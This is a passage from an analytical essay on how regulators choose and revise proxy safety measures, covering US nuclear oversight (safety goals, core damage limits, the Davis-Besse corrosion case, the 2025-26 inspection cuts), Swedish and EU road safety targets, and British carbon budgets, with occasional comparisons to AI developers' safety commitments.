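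Zuckerberg has a point that common standards could lock the whole industry into a bad measure, and perplexity could easily be one. But his approach does not solve the competition problem. A company that holds back at 0.70 while Meta continues is in the position that led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable, but he called for faster safety research rather than a common limit. That month, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a declaration, launched in Paris, promising to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Meta, Google and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

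## Nuclear safety goals and the measures that stand in for them

AI companies have not agreed on a numerical measure of safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, had to choose one even though reactor accidents that kill members of the public are so rare that counting deaths is almost useless for identifying dangerous plants. The NRC therefore uses two layers of proxy measures. First, it translates a limit on the risk of death into limits on the frequency of two kinds of accident, and engineers use models to calculate those frequencies. Second, it supervises plants using quantities it can count, such as emergency shutdowns and pump failures.

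### The 1986 goals

For decades American regulators asked whether a plant posed "undue risk" without stating how much risk was undue. They had no method for estimating the risk of a whole plant until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its objectives better. The NRC then developed its safety goals in stages, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Its advisory committee on reactor safety proposed trial numbers in 1980. The NRC published draft goals for comment in 1982, adopted a revised version for a two-year evaluation in 1983, and issued the final policy statement in 1986.

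It has two qualitative goals. People should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, nor add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical health objectives, quoted by the NRC in a later paper, support them:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
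- For the population in the area, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

"Near" means within a mile of the site boundary. For cancer, the 1983 version averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version averaged it over everyone within 10. This made the objective stricter without changing the 0.1 per cent figure, because the average no longer included the many people who live between 10 and 50 miles away and face little risk.

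The statement was never a regulation, so a plant that misses an objective has not broken a rule. In 1990 the Commission explained that the goals define "how safe is safe enough", the level beyond which further regulation is not warranted, so they mainly guide the regulator on when to stop adding requirements.

### From a death rate to a limit on accidents

Accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer kills about 2 in 1,000. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent of each rate to a neighbour's annual risk, or 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for death from cancer.

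Comparing a plant with these limits directly requires a full probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers calculate the likelihood of every sequence of failures that could damage the reactor core, then estimate whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and how it would affect people nearby. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) explains that each step is slower and more uncertain than the one before. The NRC therefore prefers proxies from the earlier steps. One is core damage frequency, limited to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for a year). The other is large early release frequency, which covers large releases of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave and is limited to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

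The conditional probability that a neighbour dies if the accident happens connects a proxy to a health objective. The study takes deliberately high values for this probability from a detailed analysis of an existing plant.

| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Limit on added risk (0.1 per cent) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
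| Proxy, at its own limit | Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | Core damage, 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of death if that accident happens | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Resulting risk per year | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Share of the limit used | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |

A plant that just meets both proxies therefore has a cancer risk one fifth of the objective's limit. The true margin is probably larger, because the 0.004 is based on the assumption that the containment is open when the core is damaged. The margin on prompt death is less than twofold. If the 0.03 were really 0.06, a plant exactly on the release limit would exceed the objective. So would two reactors on one site that are both at the limit, since their neighbours face the sum of the two risks. The NRC has traditionally calculated risk one reactor at a time, so its proxies do not account for this combined risk.

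On these figures, the cancer objective alone would permit core damage five times as often as the NRC's limit does. There were other reasons for the stricter limit. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, argued for 1 in 10,000 because it would keep accidents like Three Mile Island to about one in several decades across the industry, stop operators from relying too heavily on containment, and limit economic damage. The advisory committee had chosen the same figure as its goal. It doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that a plant was far below that figure, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures.

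The 1986 statement suggested a proxy for the health objectives, a limit of 1 in a million on any "large release", and left the staff to define "large". The staff gave up in 1993 after finding that any sensible definition made the limit far stricter than the health objectives. Large early release frequency came into use later in the decade. The NRC could see the mistake because it could calculate what each proxy implied for the outcome.

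Neither proxy can be measured from accident records. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a case, or more than three centuries of operation for the present American fleet. The NRC needed measures that would show changes sooner for day-to-day supervision.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

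In April 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, replacing an assessment system with a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and opaque. It divides performance into seven areas, called cornerstones:

- Four concern reactor safety: avoiding events that upset the plant, keeping the systems that respond to such events ready, maintaining the barriers around the fuel, and preparing for emergencies.
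- Two concern radiation, one for workers and one for the public.
- One concerns physical protection against sabotage and intruders.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that sat on the panel evaluating the pilot version, reviewed the first decade. According to UCS (2011), plant owners report nearly 20 performance indicators each quarter, and NRC inspection findings supplement them. Each indicator and finding receives a colour. The table shows the thresholds for unplanned scrams (sudden emergency shutdowns), taken from a 2009 copy of the NRC's website. It also shows what the NRC means by each colour for an inspection finding and the usual response to a single result of that colour.

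| Colour | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation | Significance of an inspection finding | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Very low | Routine ("baseline") inspection only |
| White | More than 3 | Low to moderate | Extra inspection by the NRC's regional office |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Substantial | Broader inspection by the regional office |
| Red | More than 25 | High | Intensive inspection, with headquarters involved |

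A published table, the Action Matrix, combines the results and places each reactor in one of five columns. Beyond Nuclear, a group opposed to nuclear power, compiled the ratings in *Reactor Performance* (2024), which describes how scrutiny increases from column to column. The NRC does not allow a plant in the fifth column to run. This works like a set of if-then commitments by the regulator. An operator knows in advance how the NRC will respond to a fourth scram, and the NRC would have to explain any failure to respond.

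The NRC regularly assesses the process, and an internal directive specifies which changes need the commissioners' approval and which the staff may make after notifying them.

### Replacing a bad indicator

One group of the original indicators measured how much of the time important safety systems, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps, were out of service. By May 2002, NRC staff were telling the agency's advisers that they had seen problems with these indicators and were designing a replacement. A later NRC report on the pilot project describes the faults. The indicators used short-term unavailability as a stand-in for unreliability, although a pump can be in service all year and still fail to start when needed. A single failure in a supporting system could count several times, once against each system that depended on it. The definition of unavailability also differed from the one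 in the NRC's own maintenance rule, so operators had to count unavailability in two ways.

The thresholds were also generic, which made the numbers hard to interpret. The old indicator would have treated two plants alike even if the same pump outage added far more risk at one than at the other. Suppose each plant has a 5 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year. Losing a certain pump would raise that chance to 100 in 100,000 at the first plant, but only to 6 in 100,000 at the second, which has more backup. If each pump is out of service for an extra 1 per cent of the year, the annual risk rises by 9.5 in a million at the first plant and by 0.1 in a million at the second.

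In April 2006 the NRC (2006) introduced the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. The index estimates the change in core damage frequency by adding up how far a system's unavailability and unreliability depart from baseline values. The NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)* explains that the index weights these departures by their importance to risk at that plant. The index turns white at an increase of one in a million a year, so in the example the first plant would be white and the second green.

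The replacement took about four years from the first complaints, including a pilot, while the old indicator stayed in force. That was slow, but operators were never without a measure, and the NRC could show that the new one was better by a standard it had set before the dispute and had not changed. The new index is more complex, however. It depends on each plant's own risk model, which few outsiders could check, whereas anyone can count scrams.

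### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio reportedly had good indicators before March 2002, when workers found a cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through the full thickness of the steel, about 17 centimetres, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

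None of the indicators measured the condition of the lid. One did measure leakage of cooling water, but a leak well within the permitted rate can cause corrosion for years. A serious fault could therefore develop without anyone manipulating anything, so Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain it.

Inspection was supposed to cover such gaps, but it failed too. During refuelling in 2000, an NRC inspector stationed at the plant saw a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the findings of the NRC's task force, which concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC and the industry had not followed up relevant experience at other plants, the owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not connected the information it already had. The lesson for indicators is fairly narrow, because people with better information also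 missed the fault. More indicators would have helped only if somebody had thought to measure the right thing.

The NRC issued a red finding and set up a special oversight panel, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the owner had to meet specific criteria before restarting the reactor. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had corrected the organisational problems behind the incident.

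### Nearly everything is green

Critics of the process object that nearly all the indicators are green, so they barely distinguish one plant from another. The NRC's own figures support the claim that nearly all are green. Its chart for 2000 to 2024 shows no more than 50 non-green indicators in any year, which is at most about 2.5 per cent of the total, given about 100 reactors with nearly 20 indicators each. The average number of non-green indicators per year fell by 86 per cent between the first fifteen years and the last ten.

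A drop in scrams can account for most of this steep fall in white results, without any gaming. Suppose each reactor averages one unplanned scram a year and scrams occur at random. About 19 reactors in 1,000 would then have more than three in a year. If the average halved, fewer than 2 in 1,000 would, so white results would fall by about 90 per cent. The fleet's scrams have roughly halved since the early years.

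So the plants probably did get better, while the thresholds stayed the same. The NRC had set the white threshold for scrams to pick out plants that did worse than nearly all the others in the late 1990s. Leaving it unchanged spared operators the ratchet effect, but it also meant that plants now hardly ever cross it. The red threshold was always hard to reach, since a reactor would need an emergency shutdown about every twelve days of operation. A regulator could keep the thresholds that trigger action and publish the underlying numbers beside the colours, so that people can see a plant's scrams rise gradually from zero to three.

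### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The good results have become an argument for less inspection. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to find ways to make its oversight more efficient. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its oversight process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". That July, NRC staff told inspectors to check the minimum number of items under each procedure instead of the usual average, a change that did not need the commissioners' approval.

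The larger changes are in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Together with the earlier ones, they cut direct inspection by 38 per cent, from about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site to about 1,250. The staff justified this with 25 years of trends. Scrams had halved, inspection findings worse than green had fallen by about 70 per cent, and accident precursors (events or equipment faults that made core damage appreciably more likely) had fallen by about 60 per cent, while inspection hours had fallen by only 7 per cent.

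The precursor count is the best evidence here, because the criteria for it have stayed fairly constant and it doesn't depend much on how often inspectors visit. The findings are weaker evidence, because the staff acknowledged that part of the decline in findings came from a change in how the NRC rated security problems. The staff also gave less weight to the trend in green findings, because the number depended on how inspectors interpreted the threshold for writing one up, and the regions had differed widely.

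Even sound trends cannot show how much inspection a plant needs. The staff conceded that no exact correlation was possible, and the 38 per cent does not follow from the 60 or the 70. Inspection may also be one reason for the improvement. The staff paid particular attention to procedures that seldom found anything, which resembles Anthropic's decision to stop a check on its training data that had found nothing. An inspection that finds nothing may be useless, or it may find nothing because operators expect it and are careful.

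More troubling, the staff went ahead with inspection cuts after dropping the indicator overhaul that was meant to come first. They had planned to improve the indicators to cover more of each cornerstone, then reduce inspection in the newly covered areas. After meetings with the industry, they decided that a full overhaul would not bring the expected benefits. They also proposed to abolish the separate procedure for verifying the indicators that operators report and move its main elements into other inspections. They recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse, while keeping the rest of that inspection largely unchanged. This last cut may be reasonable, because many plants have since installed lids made of more resistant alloys.

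On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the plan but cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. The staff had wanted to reduce them from 280 hours a year to 175. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) orders 175 hours every three years, an average of about 58 a year. An earlier Commission had scheduled a review of the existing engineering inspections for after January 2027, at the end of their first four-year cycle. The commissioners suspended that review and asked for one of the new programme 24 months after it starts. The agency therefore replaced the inspections before carrying out its planned review of whether they worked. On 3 April the NRC (2026) also approved a security inspection programme that uses about half the previous resources. By June it had issued new guidance on which faults inspectors should record, as described in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance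 Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

This way of revising a public commitment compares well with most of what AI developers do. Before the vote, the staff published their data and reasons, identified what needed approval, and listed the procedures they would drop. One document, a staff member's formal dissent about the screening of faults, stayed secret. The commissioners also ordered an assessment, which they expect by December 2028, of the combined effect of all the changes. They said that the NRC could adjust inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance".

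They did not define a significant decline, and one may be hard to detect in time. If the fleet has about ten accident precursors a year, the NRC would expect 20 over two years, or 25 if safety became 25 per cent worse. But even if nothing had changed, 25 or more would occur by chance about one time in six. Inspection findings will help little, because fewer inspections and a higher threshold for recording faults will reduce their number whatever happens at the plants. A better revision rule would have named the measures in advance, chosen ones that the cuts do not affect, and stated what result would restore the inspections.

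### What made the proxies possible

The NRC could derive its limits because it had models that link equipment failures, such as a failed valve, to death rates. The Reactor Safety Study supplied the method in 1975. In the early 1990s, the NRC published a study of five plants that greatly improved the estimates of what happens after core damage, and it regards that study as a turning point. Reactors suit this kind of model because most American ones belong to two related types, and engineers can list and test their physical parts, which fail according to known physics.

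Operating experience supplied failure rates for the models, because pumps and generators fail often enough that their failures can be counted, even though cores almost never melt. It also showed that the first models had underestimated the risk of some accidents, including failures of the seals on coolant pumps and single causes that disable several backups at once. Regulators could collect this information because operators have to report it and NRC inspectors work at every site.

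The proxies do not transfer easily, even to other reactors. The NRC's 2007 study warns that the limits on core damage and large early release may not suit designs that differ much from today's, because a gas-cooled reactor would release different amounts of material at different speeds, and hardly any full risk studies of such designs existed. The problem is greater for AI developers, who can count the times an agent leaves its test environment, much as operators count scrams, but have no equivalent of the 0.03 or the 0.004 for converting that count into a risk of catastrophe.

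## Road safety targets in Sweden and the European Union

Traffic kills enough people every year for road safety agencies to track deaths directly, whereas nuclear regulators need a long chain of models to connect a failed pump with a death. Researchers also know roughly how many lives seat belts and lower speeds save. After a simpler target failed, Sweden used this knowledge to build a system much like the school kitchen's, with a headline measure, supporting measures that have their own targets, and reviews scheduled years ahead.

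### The missed target of 2007

In 1997 the Swedish parliament voted unanimously for Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. *Översyn av etappmål för säkerhet på väg till 2020 och 2030* (Lindberg, Strandroth and colleagues, 2016) explains that the vote also shifted responsibility towards those who design roads and vehicles. Earlier policy had concentrated on preventing crashes by changing how people drive. Vision Zero is based on the assumption that people will make mistakes, and that designers should make those mistakes survivable, for example by putting a barrier between opposing lanes.

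Vision Zero has no deadline, so Sweden added an interim target for 2007 of at most 270 road deaths. Deaths rose from 509 in 1996 to 565 in 2000, then fell to 471 in 2007, according to yearly counts collected by TØI (2012), Norway's transport research institute. The 2007 figure was less than 8 per cent below that of 1996, although Sweden had promised a cut of nearly half.

The Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008) summarises the findings of an independent evaluation that the government had ordered in 2006, before the target fell due. Sweden missed the target mainly because it had introduced too few effective measures, but the target also had flaws. The state had chosen the number without consulting the organisations that would have to meet it, and none of them had committed to anything. The number didn't help them plan their work either. A town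 council could not tell from a target of 270 deaths whether to rebuild a junction or lower a speed limit. Nobody paid much attention to the yearly results, so a concentrated effort came too late.

Judged by the criteria for a rational goal, the target was precise and easy to evaluate but did little to guide or motivate anyone. Berg, Strandroth and Lekander, in *Monitoring performance indicators in order to reach Sweden's new road safety target*, add that it was really a goal for one state agency, while councils, the police and car makers make many of the decisions that affect road deaths.

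### Thirteen supporting measures

The Road Administration drew up the next target with some of the missing organisations, including the police, the association of local authorities, an insurer, Toyota's Swedish company and groups representing hauliers, buses and taxis. In 2009 parliament adopted the resulting target, which was to halve deaths between 2007 and 2020 and cut serious injuries by a quarter. Because a single year can be unusually good or bad, the government used the average for 2006 to 2008 as the baseline, which was about 440 deaths and made the target at most 220.

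It had thirteen supporting measures. The first four columns of the table come mainly from Berg and colleagues, who combine some measures when estimating their effects. The last column shows the changes in *2012 års översyn av etappmålen för trafiksäkerhet 2020*, a March 2012 draft (Lindberg and Darin 2012).

| Supporting measure | Starting point | Target for 2020 | Deaths prevented per year | Change in 2012 |
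|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic within the speed limit, state roads | 43% | 80% | 88 | None |
| Traffic within the speed limit, municipal streets | 52% | 80% | 29 | None |
| Traffic with a sober driver | 99.76% | 99.9% | 30 | Starting point corrected to 99.71% |
| Seat-belt use in cars | 96% | 99% | 40 | None |
| Helmet use by cyclists | 25% | 70% | 10 | Target lowered to 65%; moped helmets added |
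| New cars with the top crash-test rating | 60% | 100% | 90 | Replaced by safe cars in traffic, from 20% to 80% |
| New heavy vehicles with emergency braking | 0% | 100% | 25 | Dropped |
| Traffic on fast state roads that is separated from oncoming traffic | 52% | 75% | 62, including 12 from other rural road measures | Target raised to 85% |
| Safe crossings and safe junctions in towns (two measures) | Uncertain | None | 30 | Crossings kept, junctions dropped |
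| Emergency care, drowsy driving and public attitudes (three measures) | 12% of drivers had nearly fallen asleep | About half that; none for the others | 20 | All three dropped |

The draft also added two measures, the share of motorcycles with anti-lock brakes and the upkeep of paths for walking and cycling.

The drink-driving target shows how the planners converted a supporting measure into lives saved. At the start, 0.24 per cent of traffic had a driver over the legal limit, and analysts estimated that eliminating this would prevent about 50 deaths a year. The target of 99.9 per cent sober traffic would lower that share to 0.10 per cent, a 58 per cent reduction, which would prevent about 29 deaths a year. Berg and colleagues list 30. The calculation assumes that every drunk kilometre is equally dangerous, which is probably too optimistic because the heaviest drinkers are likely to be the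 last to stop.

The thirteen effects add up to 424 deaths prevented, but some of these are the same deaths. A drunk driver who speeds without a seat belt appears in three rows and can be saved only once. The planners therefore multiplied the total by 0.6, a correction taken from the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik:

424 × 0.6 = 254 deaths prevented

460 − 254 = 206 deaths in 2020

The figure of 460 deaths was the estimated yearly average for 2005 to 2007. The planners recommended a target of 220, which left a margin of 14. That margin was small for such an uncertain calculation. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the same calculation gives 248 deaths, and Sweden would have missed the target even if every organisation had done what was asked.

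Other inputs were also weakly supported. The expected benefit of safer cars rose from 40 lives to 90 between the first list and the final one, although the starting point and target for that measure did not change. Berg and colleagues admit that some measures were included for political or symbolic reasons and had no known effect on deaths. They also say that nobody calculated the 25 per cent target for serious injuries. Still, anyone who doubted the figure of 220 could see which input to dispute, which was not possible with the earlier figure of 270.

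The Road Administration also proposed that the government and parliament set the targets for deaths and serious injuries, and that the agency adjust the supporting measures after consulting the other organisations. This division is sensible because the agency could replace a bad measure quickly but could not relax the targets.

### The yearly results conference

Each year a group of analysts reports on deaths, injuries and every supporting measure. The organisations discuss the report at a results conference. According to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Management by Objectives*, some of them then agree on priorities for the next cycle. The Road Administration wanted only organisations that could act on the results to attend, and to send their most senior managers. International experts also reviewed the work every year.

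Some measures needed two sets of figures. For vehicle speeds, the agency planned a monthly index from 83 sites, which would give quick feedback but could not represent the whole country. It planned much larger and more expensive surveys for 2010, 2015 and 2019 to check the index. Similarly, an AI developer that reports monthly figures from its own monitoring could use an occasional thorough audit to check whether those figures still measure the same thing.

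### The review of 2012

Parliament had scheduled larger reviews for 2012 and 2016. Before the 2012 review, Trafikverket (2011), the transport agency that replaced the Road Administration, tested the supporting measures against four criteria. A measure should have a known link to deaths or serious injuries, be measurable the same way every year, be simple to collect, and stay the same over time.

Several indicators failed. The one for drowsy driving relied on asking people whether they had nearly fallen asleep at the wheel in the past year, and nobody knew how a change in their answers related to deaths. The index of public attitudes had no measurable link to deaths. The analysts wanted to keep publishing a revised version but stop calling it an indicator. The indicator for heavy vehicles had a clear link to deaths and could save 25 lives, but most of that saving depended on brakes that could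 prevent head-on collisions, and manufacturers had not yet brought those brakes to market.

The analysts treated the measures for municipal streets differently. They thought these measures were valid and recommended finding a way to collect the data instead of dropping them, even though nobody was systematically measuring speeds there and one method would have cost 17 million kronor to set up. This seems right, because an organisation that keeps only the measures it already has data for will tend to neglect whatever is hard to count.

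The reviewers also changed how they calculated the effect on deaths. They went through the fatal crashes of 2010 one at a time and asked whether the safer roads and vehicles expected by 2020 would have prevented each death, instead of adding up thirteen estimates and applying a correction. Once they had counted a death as prevented, they removed it from the list so that it could not be counted again.

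This analysis suggested that Sweden would stay comfortably below its limit of 220 deaths, and the reviewers proposed a harder target. The EU had decided to halve road deaths between 2010 and 2020, which for Sweden meant a reduction from 266 to 133. The government asked what the harder target would cost and did not adopt it. *Analysis of road safety trends 2012* records that the supporting measures changed while the limit stayed at 220.

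The government was probably right to refuse the stricter target. Deaths were exceptionally low in 2010, partly because of the weather (cold winters and cool summers tend to reduce road deaths in Sweden). The reviewers used that year alone as their baseline, although the existing target used a three-year average to keep one unusual year from distorting it. Averaging 2009 to 2011 gives 313 deaths, and half of that is 156. Accepting 133 would have let a single good year tighten the target to a level that Sweden had no realistic plan to reach.

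### The review of 2016

By the second review the decline had stalled. Lindberg and colleagues repeated the case-by-case analysis for the 270 deaths of 2014. Planned improvements would prevent 52 and growing traffic would add 10, leaving 228 in 2020. Random variation can move the yearly count by about 10 per cent, so they estimated that Sweden needed to prevent another 30 to 40 deaths to be confident of meeting the target. The 2012 forecast had been about 30 deaths lower, mainly because 2010 was an unusual year and new safety equipment was reaching cars more slowly than expected.

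The supporting measures helped to explain the stall. On state roads, only 46 per cent of traffic kept to the speed limit in 2015, compared with 43 per cent at the start and a target of 80 per cent. Average speeds had stopped falling in 2011. Road improvements made between 2005 and 2009 had saved an estimated 14 lives a year, compared with 4.4 for those made between 2010 and 2013. Police time spent on traffic offences had fallen by 20 per cent in two years. The falling number of deaths had hidden some of these problems for a while, and supporting measures are meant to reveal them.

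The measurement and the conference didn't make anybody act, though. Lindberg and colleagues praised both, but found it unclear what the participants did with the information afterwards. Regional conferences to agree on practical steps had been discussed since 2012, but none had taken place. The reviewers proposed them again, along with two more supporting measures: the correct use of motorcycles and systematic safety management by organisations. In January 2017, with three years left, *Etappmålsöversynen* (Lindberg, 2017) still listed the changes to the measures as work to be done.

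The review also showed that the target no longer counted the same deaths. The baseline of 440 included suicides, but Sweden had since started to report these separately, as other countries do. Halving deaths without suicides would have required a limit of about 210, so keeping the limit at 220 made the target easier by about ten deaths. The reviewers acknowledged this and counted the ten as extra lives to save.

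### The result in 2020 and the target for 2030

The official count for 2020 was 204 deaths, so Sweden met its target on either reading. It is hard to say how much the pandemic contributed. There was less traffic, but deaths had already fallen to 221 in 2019, and a drop of 17 in one year is within normal variation. The government had wanted to judge the result by an average but had not said which years it should cover. Lindberg and colleagues preferred to use the target year alone, because any unusual result could be analysed afterwards. The pandemic is a good reason to use an average, with the years named in advance.

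SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety research centre, reports that most of the supporting measures missed their 2019 targets, and only seat-belt use and safe cars reached them. In the original calculation, full success on those two and no progress on the rest would have prevented about 78 deaths a year, but deaths had fallen by more than 200. Partial progress on the other measures explains some of the difference, but the estimates of how many lives each measure would save were clearly rough. A supporting measure can still help people decide what to work on, even if it is a poor predictor of total deaths.

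The result for serious injuries was also a surprise. The 2016 review forecast about 4,650 in 2020, against a limit of 4,100, and concluded that Sweden would miss the target. SAFER gives about 3,800 for 2019. Gaps in hospital reporting had made the earlier figures uncertain, so it is difficult to tell how much of the difference was real improvement.

For 2030 the government has again chosen to halve road deaths, this time to at most 133, and to cut serious injuries by a quarter (Sternlund, *Målanalys och scenarier för 2030*). The baseline is the average for 2017 to 2019, according to *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026) by Trafikanalys, the government's transport analysis agency. The government had declined to adopt the same target of 133 for 2020. The two figures match because average deaths in 2017 to 2019 were back at the 2010 level of about 266.

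Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* reports that deaths fell to 213 in 2024 and 203 in 2025. To reach 133 by 2030, Sweden would have to cut them by about 8 per cent every year. Deaths have fallen by an average of 3.5 per cent a year since 1970, and at that rate there would be about 170 in 2030.

Pedestrians who fall on icy pavements or uneven paths still don't count towards the government's target, because Sweden doesn't define a fall as a traffic accident. NTF, Sweden's national road safety society, put the number seriously injured in these falls at about 3,500 a year, nearly as many as all the serious injuries that do count. The organisations involved have set their own shared target of reducing these injuries by a quarter.

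### The EU's eight indicators

The EU also aims to halve road deaths by 2030, but from the single year 2019. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) shows that this baseline would mean at most 110 deaths in Sweden, instead of the 133 allowed under the Swedish target.

In 2019 the European Commission published eight key performance indicators, which work as supporting measures:

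- vehicles within the speed limit
- correct use of seat belts and child seats
- helmet use by cyclists and motorcyclists
- drivers within the legal alcohol limit
- drivers not using a handheld phone
- new cars with a good crash-test rating
- distance driven on roads with a good safety rating
- time from the emergency call to the arrival of help.

Most of the EU's indicators resemble Sweden's. The last is close to one that Sweden dropped in 2012 because nobody had established its effect on deaths. The larger difference is that the EU has set no common targets for its indicators and has not calculated how many lives each should save. A government can therefore report that 60 per cent of its drivers keep to the speed limit without anyone knowing whether that is enough to halve deaths.

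Comparing the national figures is difficult as well. The alcohol indicator counts drivers within the legal limit, and the limits differ. A driver with 0.03 per cent alcohol in the blood is over the limit in Sweden, where it is 0.02, but within it in the many countries where it is 0.05. Sweden could raise its score by adopting the higher limit. Some countries test drivers at the roadside and others survey them, and drivers who have broken the law may not admit it. Only 18 of the 27 member states took part in the first coordinated round of measurement. These problems matter less for tracking one country over time, if it keeps the same method.

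The EU as a whole is well behind its target of halving road deaths between 2019 and 2030. Deaths fell from about 22,800 in 2019 to 18,800 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. Judged by that year alone, the policy would have seemed to be succeeding, but deaths then rose above 20,000 again. In 2024 there were just under 20,000, about 13 per cent fewer than in 2019, whereas steady progress towards the target would have required a cut of about 27 per cent. If deaths keep falling at the average rate for those five years, they will be about a quarter lower in 2030 than in 2019.

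### Whether numerical targets reduce deaths

Researchers have studied whether countries that set numerical targets reduce road deaths more than they otherwise would have. They usually compare the change in deaths after a country sets its target with the change over the same period in countries without one. Suppose deaths fall from 1,000 to 850 in the country with a target and from 2,000 to 1,900 in the comparison group. Deaths are then at 85 per cent of their earlier level in the first country and 95 per cent in the comparison group. Dividing 85 by 95 gives 0.895, so the target is associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths. Elvik used this approach in 2001.

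Wong and colleagues (2006), in *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, studied 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. Deaths fell in most of them, and the study found an appreciable association between targets and improved safety. The sizes given in the 2006 paper are unreliable because the estimates contained errors, which Allsop and colleagues (2011) set out to correct in *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets*. The results are probably weak evidence about targets with supporting measures like Sweden's, which are still uncommon. According to the British Department for Transport's *Effectiveness of road safety targets*, only about a third of countries routinely monitor deaths at intermediate points of their strategies, and far fewer also track measures such as speed or seat-belt use.

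The association also does not prove that targets caused the improvement, because governments choose whether to set one. A government that cares about road deaths is more likely to adopt a target, but it is also more likely to build barriers and enforce speed limits, and might have done so without a target. A comparison group corrects for trends that all countries share, such as safer cars, but not for differences in how determined governments are. Wong and Sze, in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable*, accept that targets may not themselves reduce deaths and regard them as a useful sign of a government's commitment. Governments may also set targets after unusually bad years, and deaths would probably have fallen after those years anyway.

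Sweden has tried both a headline target alone and one supported by indicators, conferences and reviews. Comparing the two periods avoids differences between countries but leaves other problems. Under the headline target alone, there were 471 road deaths in 2007, compared with about 344 if deaths had fallen by the long-run 3.5 per cent a year from 1996. With the supporting measures in place, there were 204 in 2020, compared with about 277 if deaths had fallen at the same rate from the baseline of 440. The second result is weaker evidence for the redesign than these totals suggest, because nearly all of the extra improvement came between 2007 and 2010, when the new system had hardly started. Progress stalled in the years when the conferences, indicators and reviews were all running. Lindberg and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths during that decade mainly to safer cars and to barriers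 that Sweden had been installing since the late 1990s, and they note that deaths also tend to fall in recessions.

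## Scheduled reviews of emissions targets in Britain and the United States

Sweden scheduled reviews of its road safety target years ahead but left the government free to ignore what the reviewers proposed. Britain and the United States set legal rules for revising their greenhouse gas targets. In Britain, a minister may change a target only on grounds set out in the law and after advice from an independent committee. The United States set vehicle standards in 2012 and required one review, by the agency that had written them. American officials have since weakened, tightened and finally repealed those standards. No British government has yet amended one of its five-year emissions limits.

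### Britain's carbon budgets

The *Climate Change Act 2008* makes a cabinet minister responsible for ensuring that net emissions in 2050, after removals and purchased credits, are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. (The original figure was 80 per cent.)

To keep governments from leaving the work to their successors, the Act also requires a carbon budget, a legal cap on the country's total emissions, for each five-year period from 2008. Lower emissions in a mild winter can offset higher emissions in a cold one within the same period. The minister must set each budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before the period starts.

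The table gives the budgets in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that measures other gases by the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The results come from the UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024), and the seventh cap comes from a statement to Parliament by the energy secretary, Miliband (2026).

| Budget | Years | Year of decision | Cap | Average per year | Result |
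|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–2012 | 2009 | 3,018 | 604 | 36 below the cap |
| Second | 2013–2017 | 2009 | 2,782 | 556 | 384 below |
| Third | 2018–2022 | 2009 | 2,544 | 509 | 391 below |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | 2011 | 1,950 | 390 | On track |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 2016 | 1,725 | 345 | |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 2021 | 965 | 193 | |
| Seventh | 2038–2042 | 2026 | 535 | 107 | |

The sixth and seventh budgets also cover Britain's share of international aviation and shipping, which the earlier ones leave out.

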